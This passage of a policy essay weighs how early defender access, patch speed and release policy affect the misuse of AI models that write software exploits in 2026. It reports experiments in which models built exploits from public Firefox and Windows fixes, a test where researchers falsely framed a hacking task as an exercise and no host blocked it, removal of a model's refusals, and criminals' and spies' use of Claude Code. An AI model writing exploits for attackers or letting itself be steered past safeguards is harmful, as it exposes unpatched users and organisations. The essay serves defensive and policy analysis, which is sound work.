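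The clearest example is GPT-2. The two graduates who reproduced it in 2019 were deliberately copying a model that OpenAI had announced and described, which they couldn't have done without the announcement. But OpenAI had also explained a good deal about how it built the model, so we can't tell from this case what would have happened if it had revealed only what GPT-2 could do.

The timing of the 2026 releases gives little support to the idea. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview too soon for OpenAI to have built it in response. DeepSeek released V4-Pro one day after GPT-5.5. On AISI's short hacking tasks, V4-Pro matched a closed model from only five months earlier, so the lag on those tasks had shortened before Mythos Preview's announcement could have had much effect.

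GLM-5.3 is a better candidate, because Z.ai launched it 129 days after that announcement, which was enough time to add the cyber exercises that Axios reports. But Z.ai said the improvement surprised it. A company trying to match Mythos Preview would probably have been less surprised, though Z.ai could have been presenting a deliberate choice as an accident. Z.ai might also have trained the same skill anyway, since coding agents that can find flaws are useful to ordinary customers.

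Staying silent would also have had drawbacks. Anthropic could hardly have recruited some 50 organisations to repair their software without telling them why, and a secret shared so widely would probably have leaked. According to AISI, the jumps in April also prompted international warnings to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. A developer can reveal less by describing a model's abilities without explaining how it trained them. This protects a new training method, but it will do little to slow a competitor that already uses similar methods and only needs a reason to apply them to hacking.

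## How quickly attackers and defenders use a new capability

By the end of August 2026, anyone with enough hardware could run GLM-5.3 and have much of the exploit-writing skill that Anthropic's Glasswing partners had been using since April. To cause harm with the model, an attacker still has to pick a target, build an exploit that works on it, deliver the exploit and avoid getting caught. Before a head start protects anyone, defenders have to confirm that a flaw is real, write a fix, release it and get people to install it. If a company found a flaw in April but its customers still hadn't installed the fix in September, the head start didn't protect them.

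### Glasswing's findings and repairs

Glasswing had turned up more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, but Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed. Outsiders can't count the fixes, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly repair their own software, as Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026). Some partners seem to have worked fast. Palo Alto Networks, for example, put over five times as many patches as usual into one release.

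Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to follow because the company publishes running totals on a dashboard. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quotes the figures for May. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives those for early September, and Anthropic (2026) those for November:

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
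|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,500 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched roughly 400 of these open-source flaws by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, about 20 weeks after Glasswing began. Many thousands of possible flaws were still unchecked.

The backlog has grown since. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch everything already reported. The actual time should be shorter, because many reports will turn out to be wrong or duplicates. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything at once.

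Checking a report takes time even when there is nothing to fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had gone through 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and the six he had confirmed were of low severity. Curl has been searched for flaws unusually thoroughly, so other projects may get better reports. But Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings. Maintainers who trust the model's ratings could easily spend their time on the wrong repairs.

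*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, gives a much lower number of fixes. It counts 217, of which 15 came after early September. Those numbers come from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual flaws, whereas the dashboard gives totals. The ledger may lag because Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, often weeks after the patch. That could explain the difference, though Anthropic should explain it itself. By either count, maintainers have patched only a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

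VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number is hard to interpret, because it would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before anyone attacked them.

Companies that repair their own code have patched vulnerabilities much faster than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, about 700 a week. Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview, so the open-source projects' main problem was not the lack of a better model. Many depend on volunteers, and Anthropic reports that some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

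### Firefox's 423 fixes

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got much more out of early access. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Most of the jump came from Mythos Preview, which was used to find roughly 300 of the 423 bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes 271 of them to the model's first search, whose results went into Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview and the rest with other models or older methods.

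The monthly number had already risen from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to between 60 and 70 in February and March, when Mozilla was using the publicly available Opus 4.6. By the time Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla had a system for running many searches in parallel, removing duplicates and passing each bug to the right engineer, so it could start using the new model almost immediately. Even so, over 100 people contributed code to the repairs, and few open-source projects could match that.

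Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity. An attacker usually has to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection, so this doesn't mean the model had found 180 ways to take over a computer. But fixing one bug can block an attack that combines it with others, so fixing the less serious bugs helps too.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can now win decisively. According to Mozilla, Mythos Preview found no bugs that an elite human researcher could not have found, and a program written so that people can understand it contains a limited number of bugs. If machines can find them all cheaply, attackers can no longer rely on finding one that everyone else has missed. Mozilla concedes that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, in which case new bugs might appear as fast as old ones are fixed.

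The argument is plausible for a company with Mozilla's staff and control over updates. But Firefox still had serious bugs after April. In October, GLM-5.3 broke into it repeatedly, partly by using a flaw Mozilla had not yet found.

### Why a fix can help attackers

A security fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can use that knowledge throughout the patch gap. For an open-source program such as Firefox, the gap can begin days or weeks before the new version comes out, because the corrected code is already public.

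Turning a patch into an attack used to be slow, specialised work, which gave defenders some protection. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

Some recent attacks came much sooner. Digital Today cites a Google report in which attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed. Attackers exploited another program, Marimo, in under ten hours. These cases show that some attackers are ready to act within a day, though they don't establish that AI wrote the exploits.

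### Two experiments on the patch gap

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much exploit writing AI can do by itself. They gave several Claude models 18 recent fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. The models worked without internet access or cyber safeguards and could examine the software before and after each fix. An exploit counted only if it read a secret file that the browser should have protected, and worked on the old version but not the repaired one.

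Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the 18 fixes. It finished the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. In one case, users would have had to wait another 18 days for the release containing the fix. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, and two older models built one each.

The second test used 21 fixes for the core of Windows, for which the models had no source code. The models started with an ordinary user's limited rights and had to gain full control of the machine. Mythos Preview produced eight complete exploits at a total cost of $15,700, and no other model produced any. One used a flaw that Microsoft had rated "unlikely" to be exploited. That rating reflects what human researchers can do, so companies that use it to decide which patches can wait may need to reconsider.

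Neither test was a complete attack on a stranger's computer. The Firefox exploits ran on the JavaScript component alone, without the browser's other defences, and the Windows exploits assumed that the attacker already had access to the machine. Also, only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview in June.

Epoch AI's experiment removed most of these limits. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the complete Firefox browser and only the information public when each version came out. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that the model was initially told to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then worked without further help.

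GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

| | Anthropic, Firefox | Anthropic, Windows | Epoch AI, Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
| Target | JavaScript component | Core of the operating system | Complete browser |
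| Successes | 8 of 18 fixes | 8 of 21 fixes | 6 of 6 releases |
| Time | First in under 1 hour, all in about 12 | Hours | 12 to 48 hours per release |
| Cost per success | Not reported | About $2,000 | About $1,000 |

The rates don't show that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking. Mythos Preview had to exploit particular fixes, including some that may have been nearly useless to an attacker, while GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising one in each release. The six successes were also not independent. All the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder, at least until somebody finds another flaw to replace it.

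The $1,000 also excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic test environment. A criminal could skip some of this, but would have to find victims and bring them to the page. Epoch AI spent a similar amount on Google Chrome, where GLM-5.3 failed. This one failure shows that the Firefox result doesn't apply to every browser, but it doesn't prove that Chrome is safe from open-weight models.

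Ament and colleagues falsely described the task as a security exercise, as an attacker could, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work.

### How many days faster patching saves

Let *G* be the number of days between a fix becoming visible and a user installing it, and *E* the number of days an attacker needs to build an exploit from the fix. Then

days exposed = *G* − *E*

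or zero if *E* is larger. For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait until release was 19 days. If a user installs the release at once and an attacker needs a month, the user is never exposed. If the attacker needs two days, as GLM-5.3 did at most, the user is exposed for 17.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. With *G* at seven days and *E* at two, exposure falls to five days. A faster attacker's model that cut *E* to 12 hours would add only a day and a half, so exposure now depends almost entirely on *G*, which software makers and users control. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which could remove the wait before release. This is harder for open-source projects, whose contributors normally work in public.

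Most organisations patch much more slowly than browsers do. Even Windows Autopatch, a fairly fast Microsoft service, takes a week to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces restarts only on day 11. The rating agency Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

Defenders often have good reasons to delay patching. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that security teams have to test patches to avoid crashing their own systems, and that many fixes require downtime. A hospital can't restart its equipment whenever an update appears. Medical devices and industrial control systems may have to wait for a fixed maintenance date or for the manufacturer, and some will stay vulnerable for years.

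Early access to a strong model doesn't solve this problem and can briefly make it worse. Each of Mozilla's 423 fixes removed a flaw for people who updated, but attackers could also study the fix to learn how to attack those who hadn't. Finding the flaws is still worthwhile, because attackers with similar models would eventually find many of them anyway, but the benefit depends on how quickly the fixes reach users. Xiao and colleagues argue that a more lasting solution is to prevent whole classes of bugs, for example by rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors. This takes much longer than a patch, but it doesn't depend on fixing each flaw before attackers exploit it.

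### Misuse that developers have caught

Developers' threat reports show that some attackers adopt new tools within months. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and in some cases demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic disrupted the operation in July, about two months after making Claude Code generally available. It banned the accounts and built a classifier to detect similar activity, but the criminal had already stolen the data.

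In a second case, in mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the organisations affected. It published its findings in November and estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers still had to check Claude's results because it made things up, such as login details that didn't work.

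Anthropic gave the date on which it detected the spying but not when the group's first malicious request arrived, so outsiders can't work out how long the group went unnoticed. Better monitoring would shorten that interval. Detection came too late for some victims, and the account bans stopped only further use of Claude by those accounts.

OpenAI's reports are less dramatic. Between February 2024, when it began this reporting, and October 2025, the company disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. It concluded that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up familiar methods and had not gained new kinds of attack from its models. This need not contradict Anthropic's cases, since extortion and espionage are also old crimes. An attacker who can do the work of a team is more dangerous even without a new method.

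Threat reports cover only the misuse that a developer noticed and decided to publish. A rise from 10 cases one year to 20 the next could mean that attacks doubled or that detection improved. The developer sees only the part of an operation that uses its models, so it may not know whether the victim lost anything or whether the attacker could have done the same with another tool. Developers also have commercial reasons to present their models as powerful and their monitoring as effective.

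The largest omission is misuse of models that nobody monitors, such as downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could use privately run models to manage teams of hacking agents through a whole break-in, much as in the two cases Anthropic described.

Evidence about attackers' use of open-weight models has to come from victims and outside investigators. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. This doesn't establish that the attackers used an open-weight model, because agent software can also connect to a hosted model.

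By 6 October, more than five weeks after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers this an argument against banning open models, according to the Donweb blog's *GLM-5.3*. The lack of reports is some evidence against an immediate wave of spectacular attacks, which people would probably have noticed. It is little evidence against quieter crimes, because investigators usually can't tell from an exploit which model wrote it, and victims may take months to discover a break-in. Anthropic took about two months to publish the spying case even though it had the attackers' requests on its own servers.

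### Why biological defences take longer

Mozilla can write a repair once and send it to some 200 million Firefox users at almost no extra cost. A vaccine has to go through trials, and then somebody has to manufacture and deliver every dose. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully trialled vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. That was very fast by historical standards, yet most people in the world waited much longer for a dose. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time for a new vaccine to 100 days, which is still about five times as long as the 19 days Firefox users waited for a fix.

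A head start of a few months also helps defenders much less in biology than in software. A software company can find a flaw and remove it before any attacker knows about it. Nobody can remove people's susceptibility to a disease in the same way, and scientists can't finish a vaccine against a pathogen they have never seen. A biological version of Glasswing could speed up research on vaccines and treatments, but it could not produce anything like Mozilla's 271 repairs in one release.

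Attackers are also slower with biological weapons than with hacking. Instructions from a model don't supply the materials, equipment or laboratory skill to make a weapon, and a failed experiment can set them back weeks, whereas a hacking agent can try again within minutes. This gives the authorities more chances to notice preparations, for instance when someone orders suspicious genetic material. However, if an attacker manages to release a contagious disease, it can spread for months before a vaccine is ready.

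Some biological defences, such as good ventilation, stockpiles of masks and routine wastewater testing, can help against diseases that nobody has identified yet, much as safer programming languages prevent bugs that nobody has found. Governments and building owners have to put these biological defences in place years ahead, so a warning a few months before a model's release would come too late for most of that work.

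## How much risk a developer can remove

A developer that withholds a dangerous ability or guards it well delays attackers until they can get the same ability elsewhere. The value of that delay depends on how much misuse the safeguards stop, how soon a substitute becomes available, and what defenders do in the meantime. A rough calculation can show which factor matters most.

### A simple calculation

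The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that without safeguards, people would use one dangerous ability, such as exploit writing, to cause harm at a constant rate for *T* months. The developer's safeguards stop a share *e* of that harm. After *L* months, a substitute without effective safeguards appears and every attacker switches to it. The safeguards therefore help for only *L* of the *T* months:

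share of harm averted = *eL* / *T*

Let *T* be 24 months and *L* be 4.7 months, about the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Let *e* be 0.9, roughly what a hosted model achieves if a new bypass appears 30 days after each fix and the developer needs three days to repair it. The developer then averts 18% of the harm. Perfect safeguards would avert only 20%, because attackers can use another model for the remaining 19.3 months.

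Defenders can make the delay more valuable. If they use it to remove a lasting share *d* of the later harm, for instance by repairing software, then

total share averted = *eL* / *T* + *d*(1 − *L* / *T*)

With *d* at 0.3, the repairs add 24 percentage points and the total rises to 42%, so more than half of the benefit now comes from the defenders' work. *d* should include only repairs that defenders would not have made without the delay.

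| Inputs | Safeguards alone | With lasting repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values: *e* = 0.9, *L* = 4.7, *T* = 24, *d* = 0.3 | 18% | 42% |
| Weaker safeguards: *e* = 0.5 | 10% | 34% |
| Earlier substitute: *L* = 4 | 15% | 40% |
| Later substitute: *L* = 12 | 45% | 60% |
| Longer period of harm: *T* = 60 | 7% | 35% |
| Fewer repairs: *d* = 0.1 | 18% | 26% |
| More repairs: *d* = 0.5 | 18% | 58% |

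From the starting values, raising *e* by ten percentage points adds two points to the total, while raising *d* by ten points adds eight. A developer whose safeguards already work well can therefore achieve more by helping defenders than by perfecting the safeguards.

An extra month before the substitute arrives adds only 2.5 points if *d* stays the same. But defenders can repair more in the extra time. If they work at a steady pace and reach 30% after 4.7 months, another month brings them to 36% and raises the total by about seven points, to 49%.

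### Attackers who do not switch

The least realistic assumption is that every attacker switches as soon as a substitute exists. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions that must hold for a developer to weaken its misuse safeguards without raising the total risk. Attackers must know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

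Attackers also differ in what they can do. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes them by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. A patient, well-funded group can wait for an open-weight model and rent the hardware to run it, whereas someone acting on impulse may give up when a chatbot refuses.

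Let *w* be the share of the harm that comes from attackers who switch. The safeguards keep working against the others, so without any repairs

share of harm averted = *e*[*L* / *T* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *L* / *T*)]

If *w* is 0.8, the safeguards avert 32% of the harm instead of 18%, and if *w* is 0.5, they avert 54%. This assumption therefore matters more than most inputs in the table. However, *w* measures harm rather than the number of attackers, and amateurs may make up half of all attackers but cause only a small part of the damage.

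An attacker may also need the stronger model for only one difficult step and use an open-weight model for the rest. In Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1, a second model supplied decisive parts of four exploits. Safeguards on the stronger model can therefore remain useful even after another model can do part of the work.

Harm is unlikely to be constant either. Suppose it rises steadily from zero over the 24 months. If it rises because computing gets cheaper, the first months contain little harm, and even perfect safeguards avert only 4% of the total. If it rises because attackers need practice, which they can start only when they get the ability, the delay pushes back the whole increase, and perfect safeguards avert 35%.

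The calculation also holds only if the dangerous period ends on a fixed date, such as the day software makers finish replacing vulnerable code. If people start preparing only after the first attacks, a delay postpones the harm without reducing it.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Once every attacker has switched, the developer's safeguards no longer prevent any harm in the simple calculation. Companies use similar reasoning when they justify a release by its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask how much open-weight models add to the risk from closed models and older technology, such as web search. An answer takes six steps:

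1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of additional risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. In their own analysis, they found that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Open-weight models had already caused clear harm through such images, and some of these models ran on a phone.

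The result for software was reasonable in February 2024, when the team knew of no attacker who had used an open-weight model in this way. It also rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Since then, Epoch AI has used GLM-5.3 to attack six versions of Firefox, so the old estimate can't support a release today. The framework is still useful because it shows which assumption needs checking. Kapoor and colleagues did not intend it as a complete rule for releases, since it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

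The result also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline with, for example, only 2023 technology from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Suppose a company accepts any release that raises the current risk by no more than 5%. If ten releases each raise it by the full 5%, the risk ends up 63% higher, although every release met the standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could hide such an increase across the industry.

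The problem is worse for open weights because a developer can't withdraw them if the total risk turns out to be too high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release only against the previous one. A fixed baseline avoids this. Anthropic uses one in its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. But a fixed baseline also counts help that attackers can already get elsewhere as if it came from the new model. Publishing both comparisons would show how much risk one release adds and how far the total has risen.

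Under Meta's 2025 safety framework, according to Williams and colleagues, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without "this particular model". If two models could each enable the scenario, neither would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each company could claim that its precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

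Counting models that rivals have not yet released is even harder to justify. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that every company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A model that a rival may release next year does no harm today, so a developer that uses it as an excuse gives up all of *L*.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive checks for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed models. That threshold could miss the most important releases. GLM-5.3 was less capable than the best closed models but more capable than any other model an attacker could download. To assess misuse risk, a developer should compare its model with what attackers can use, which excludes closed models with good safeguards.

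### Whom withholding delays

A delay affects defenders as well as attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model in which each group finds a substitute at its own constant rate, whether through theft, a foreign release or some other route. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months. Commey separates sophisticated attackers, who actively look for substitutes, from opportunistic ones, who mostly use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are a large, scattered group that includes software maintainers.

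Restricting the original model gives more time with the ability to whichever group finds substitutes faster, sophisticated attackers or defenders. Commey gives earlier access more weight, but which group has the advantage still depends only on which is faster.

We can use the same rates to estimate what publishing the model would add. At a rate of λ per year, the chance of still having no substitute after *h* years is e^(−λ*h*). If the rate is 2.6 a year for attackers and 0.7 for defenders, 27% of attackers and 70% of defenders would still have no substitute after six months. Publishing the model then would therefore give a new capability to a much larger share of defenders than of attackers.

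Publication may still be the worse choice. If the ability is more than about two and a half times as useful to attackers as to defenders, publication helps attackers more even in this example. It also gives opportunistic attackers nearly the full ability, because few of them would have found a substitute. Commey shows that severe opportunistic misuse or large irreversible losses can make restriction better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

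Commey treats the two groups' searches as independent, but an open-weight release gives both access on the same day. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders excluded from Project Glasswing could download it too. After such a release, the important difference is who can use the ability first. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital can download the model but probably can't run it.

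### The chance that defenders finish first

A developer can try to avoid delaying defenders by giving some of them early access. The head start helps only if those defenders put protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute.

Let the selected defenders finish at a rate of *m* a year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of *s* a year. The chance that the defenders finish in a short interval d*u* around time *u* is *m*e^(−*mu*) d*u*. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that moment is e^(−*su*). Multiplying these and adding up the results from the start until the public release at time *t* gives

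chance that defenders finish first = ∫₀ᵗ *m*e^(−(*m*+*s*)*u*) d*u* = *m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m*+*s*)*t*))

With *m* = 4, *s* = 2.6 and *t* = 0.5, the defenders need three months on average, about as long as organisations typically take to patch a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Attackers need 4.6 months on average, and the public release comes after six. The defenders finish first 58% of the time.

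| Change | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Public release after two weeks | 14% |
| No public release | 61% |
| Defenders twice as fast (*m* = 8) | 75% |
| Attackers half as fast (*s* = 1.3) | 70% |
| Defenders need two years on average (*m* = 0.5) | 13% |

Extending the six-month delay indefinitely adds only about two points, because one side has usually finished by then. Helping defenders work twice as fast adds 17 points. A developer choosing between a longer delay and more help with writing and testing patches should therefore usually choose the help, unless the planned delay is only a few weeks.

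The constant rates make the result somewhat pessimistic. With them, a substitute is as likely to appear in the first week as in any later week, but a competitor can hardly train a comparable model in a week. If the substitute instead arrives after exactly 4.6 months, the same defenders finish first 79% of the time.

These percentages apply only to defenders who have access. If those defenders are responsible for half of the likely targets and 58% of them finish in time, they protect 29% of all likely targets. This is close to the 0.3 used for *d* in the simple calculation, but it requires the programme to cover half of the targets and the repairs to hold.

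### Comparing four release policies

Commey compares four policies in 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each combination gets a score for benefits minus harms, and the policy with the highest score wins:

| Policy | What the developer does | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove | 43.6% |
| Defenders first | Gives selected defenders access, then publishes | 31.3% |
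| Controlled access | Keeps the model hosted or limits who can use it | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once with few safeguards | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With wider ranges, controlled access wins 32.3% of the time, almost as often as safeguarded open weights. The shares also reflect an assumption that open weights bring larger general benefits, such as privacy and competition. Controlled access wins 31.5% of the combinations where Commey makes that advantage smallest, but only 6.5% where it is largest.

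The leading policy also relies on removable safeguards to deter 30% to 85% of opportunistic misuse. People published versions of GLM-5.3 without its refusals within days, so the lower end seems more realistic for anyone able to find and run one.

In Commey's main example, giving defenders access first does slightly better than publishing immediately with safeguards. Sophisticated attackers in this example need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders need 1.43 years. AISI measured a lag of only four to seven months for open-weight models. Commey cautions that a gap between release dates is not the same as an attacker's waiting time. Attackers may need more months to get a new model working, or they may steal or copy one sooner.

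The difference makes a head start much less likely to succeed. With Commey's other values unchanged, raising the rate at which attackers find substitutes from 0.95 to 2.6 a year lowers the selected defenders' chance of finishing first from 72% to 49%. Commey varies the attackers' speed, but only about 7% of the combinations have attackers that fast, if the combinations cover the chosen ranges evenly. Controlled access wins 12.9% of the time when attackers are in the fastest quarter of the range, compared with 25.3% in the slowest quarter. The measured lags therefore weaken the case for long restrictions and make it more urgent that defenders use a short one well.

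### Whether a short delay is worth it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that permanently preventing a dangerous ability from spreading is the wrong goal. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of reproducing any particular ability falls quickly. An ability that first required a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming computer a few years later.

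Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time between an ability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability. Society can prepare during this time, with or without using AI. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery after attacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends reducing the harm an ability causes once it has spread, because controlling its spread becomes harder as more developers can build it.

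A developer can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access or by forecasting the ability earlier. Forecasting has the advantage of taking nothing away from honest users. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that public defences depend on the time between a developer's warning to the government and the spread of the ability to dangerous users. A company that keeps a new ability secret during months of internal use shortens that time.

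Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or new techniques suddenly make published models better at hacking. Z.ai came close to the second case when it greatly improved an already published base model through further training.

Some critics object to the measures needed to stop an ability from spreading. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because weapons need enriched uranium. This is a strong argument against a permanent worldwide ban on dangerous models, but a much weaker one against a company keeping its own model private for six months, because that requires no surveillance of anyone else.

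A better objection to a private delay is that it can leave honest users without help in an emergency, as happened to Hugging Face after the July break-in. Commey suggests two ways to reduce this risk without opening a model to everyone, both of which would have to be ready before an attack. Important organisations could keep an approved model on their own machines, or developers could offer identified emergency teams a special mode with close logging.

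Companies also profit from restricting access, whether or not the restriction protects anyone, because a hosted model brings in subscriptions and makes customers dependent on its developer. Commey also notes that a company can gain from publishing weights, since this helps its product become a standard while other people suffer the harm from misuse. A policy isn't necessarily harmful because a developer profits from it, but outsiders should ask what defenders will do during a proposed delay and who will check that they have done it.

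The case for even a short delay is strongest when the possible harm is large and irreversible. Suppose unrestricted access to an ability creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each month, which adds up to 21.4% over 24 months. Safeguards that stop 90% of the danger for the first 4.7 months lower the 24-month chance to 18.0%. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, this reduction of 3.4 percentage points saves 34,000 lives on average, even if defenders make no use of the time.

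Waiting also leaves a developer free to publish later, while publication can't be undone. Clymer and colleagues recommend caution with AI that could rapidly improve itself to catastrophic abilities, until someone shows that society can withstand the attacks it would make possible. Taken literally, this advice could justify waiting for years, and a competitor may release the same ability in the meantime. Waiting can also cause permanent losses, for example if an attack kills patients at a hospital that lacks good defensive tools.

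A developer should be most willing to wait when its model would be the first one attackers could download that has a catastrophic ability, such as giving serious help with biological weapons. Defenders could do little in a few months, so *d* would be close to zero, but the harm averted during the delay could be enormous. The case for waiting is weakest when attackers already have an equally good substitute but many defenders don't have one.

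### Misalignment without a substitute

A developer that fixes misalignment in its own model lowers the total risk even if a rival releases an unsafe one, but every unsafe model still adds to that total. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of human control, and say that adding a second such model could double the risk. If three developers each release a model with an independent 1% risk, the total is about 3%, and a developer that makes its own model completely safe removes about a third of it.

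A developer can remove a much smaller share of the risk if every model is very dangerous. In the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, one participant suggests that with three to ten leading developers, each should account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. Another objects with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing disaster. The total risk is then 99.2%, and making one developer safe lowers it only to 96%. Each developer could truthfully say it adds only 3.2 percentage points, even though the three together make disaster almost certain. At that level of danger, a developer's marginal contribution is a very poor test of whether its conduct is acceptable.

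At lower levels of risk, a developer has more lasting influence over misalignment than over misuse. If a developer accounts for a fifth of the total risk and removes 90% of its share, the total falls by 18%. This is the same reduction as in the first misuse calculation, but it doesn't end after 4.7 months. The developer's actual share depends partly on how many people use each model, since harms such as those from bad medical advice grow with the number of users. If a fix makes the product slower or delays its release, some customers may switch to a rival whose model has the same fault, which cancels part of the reduction.

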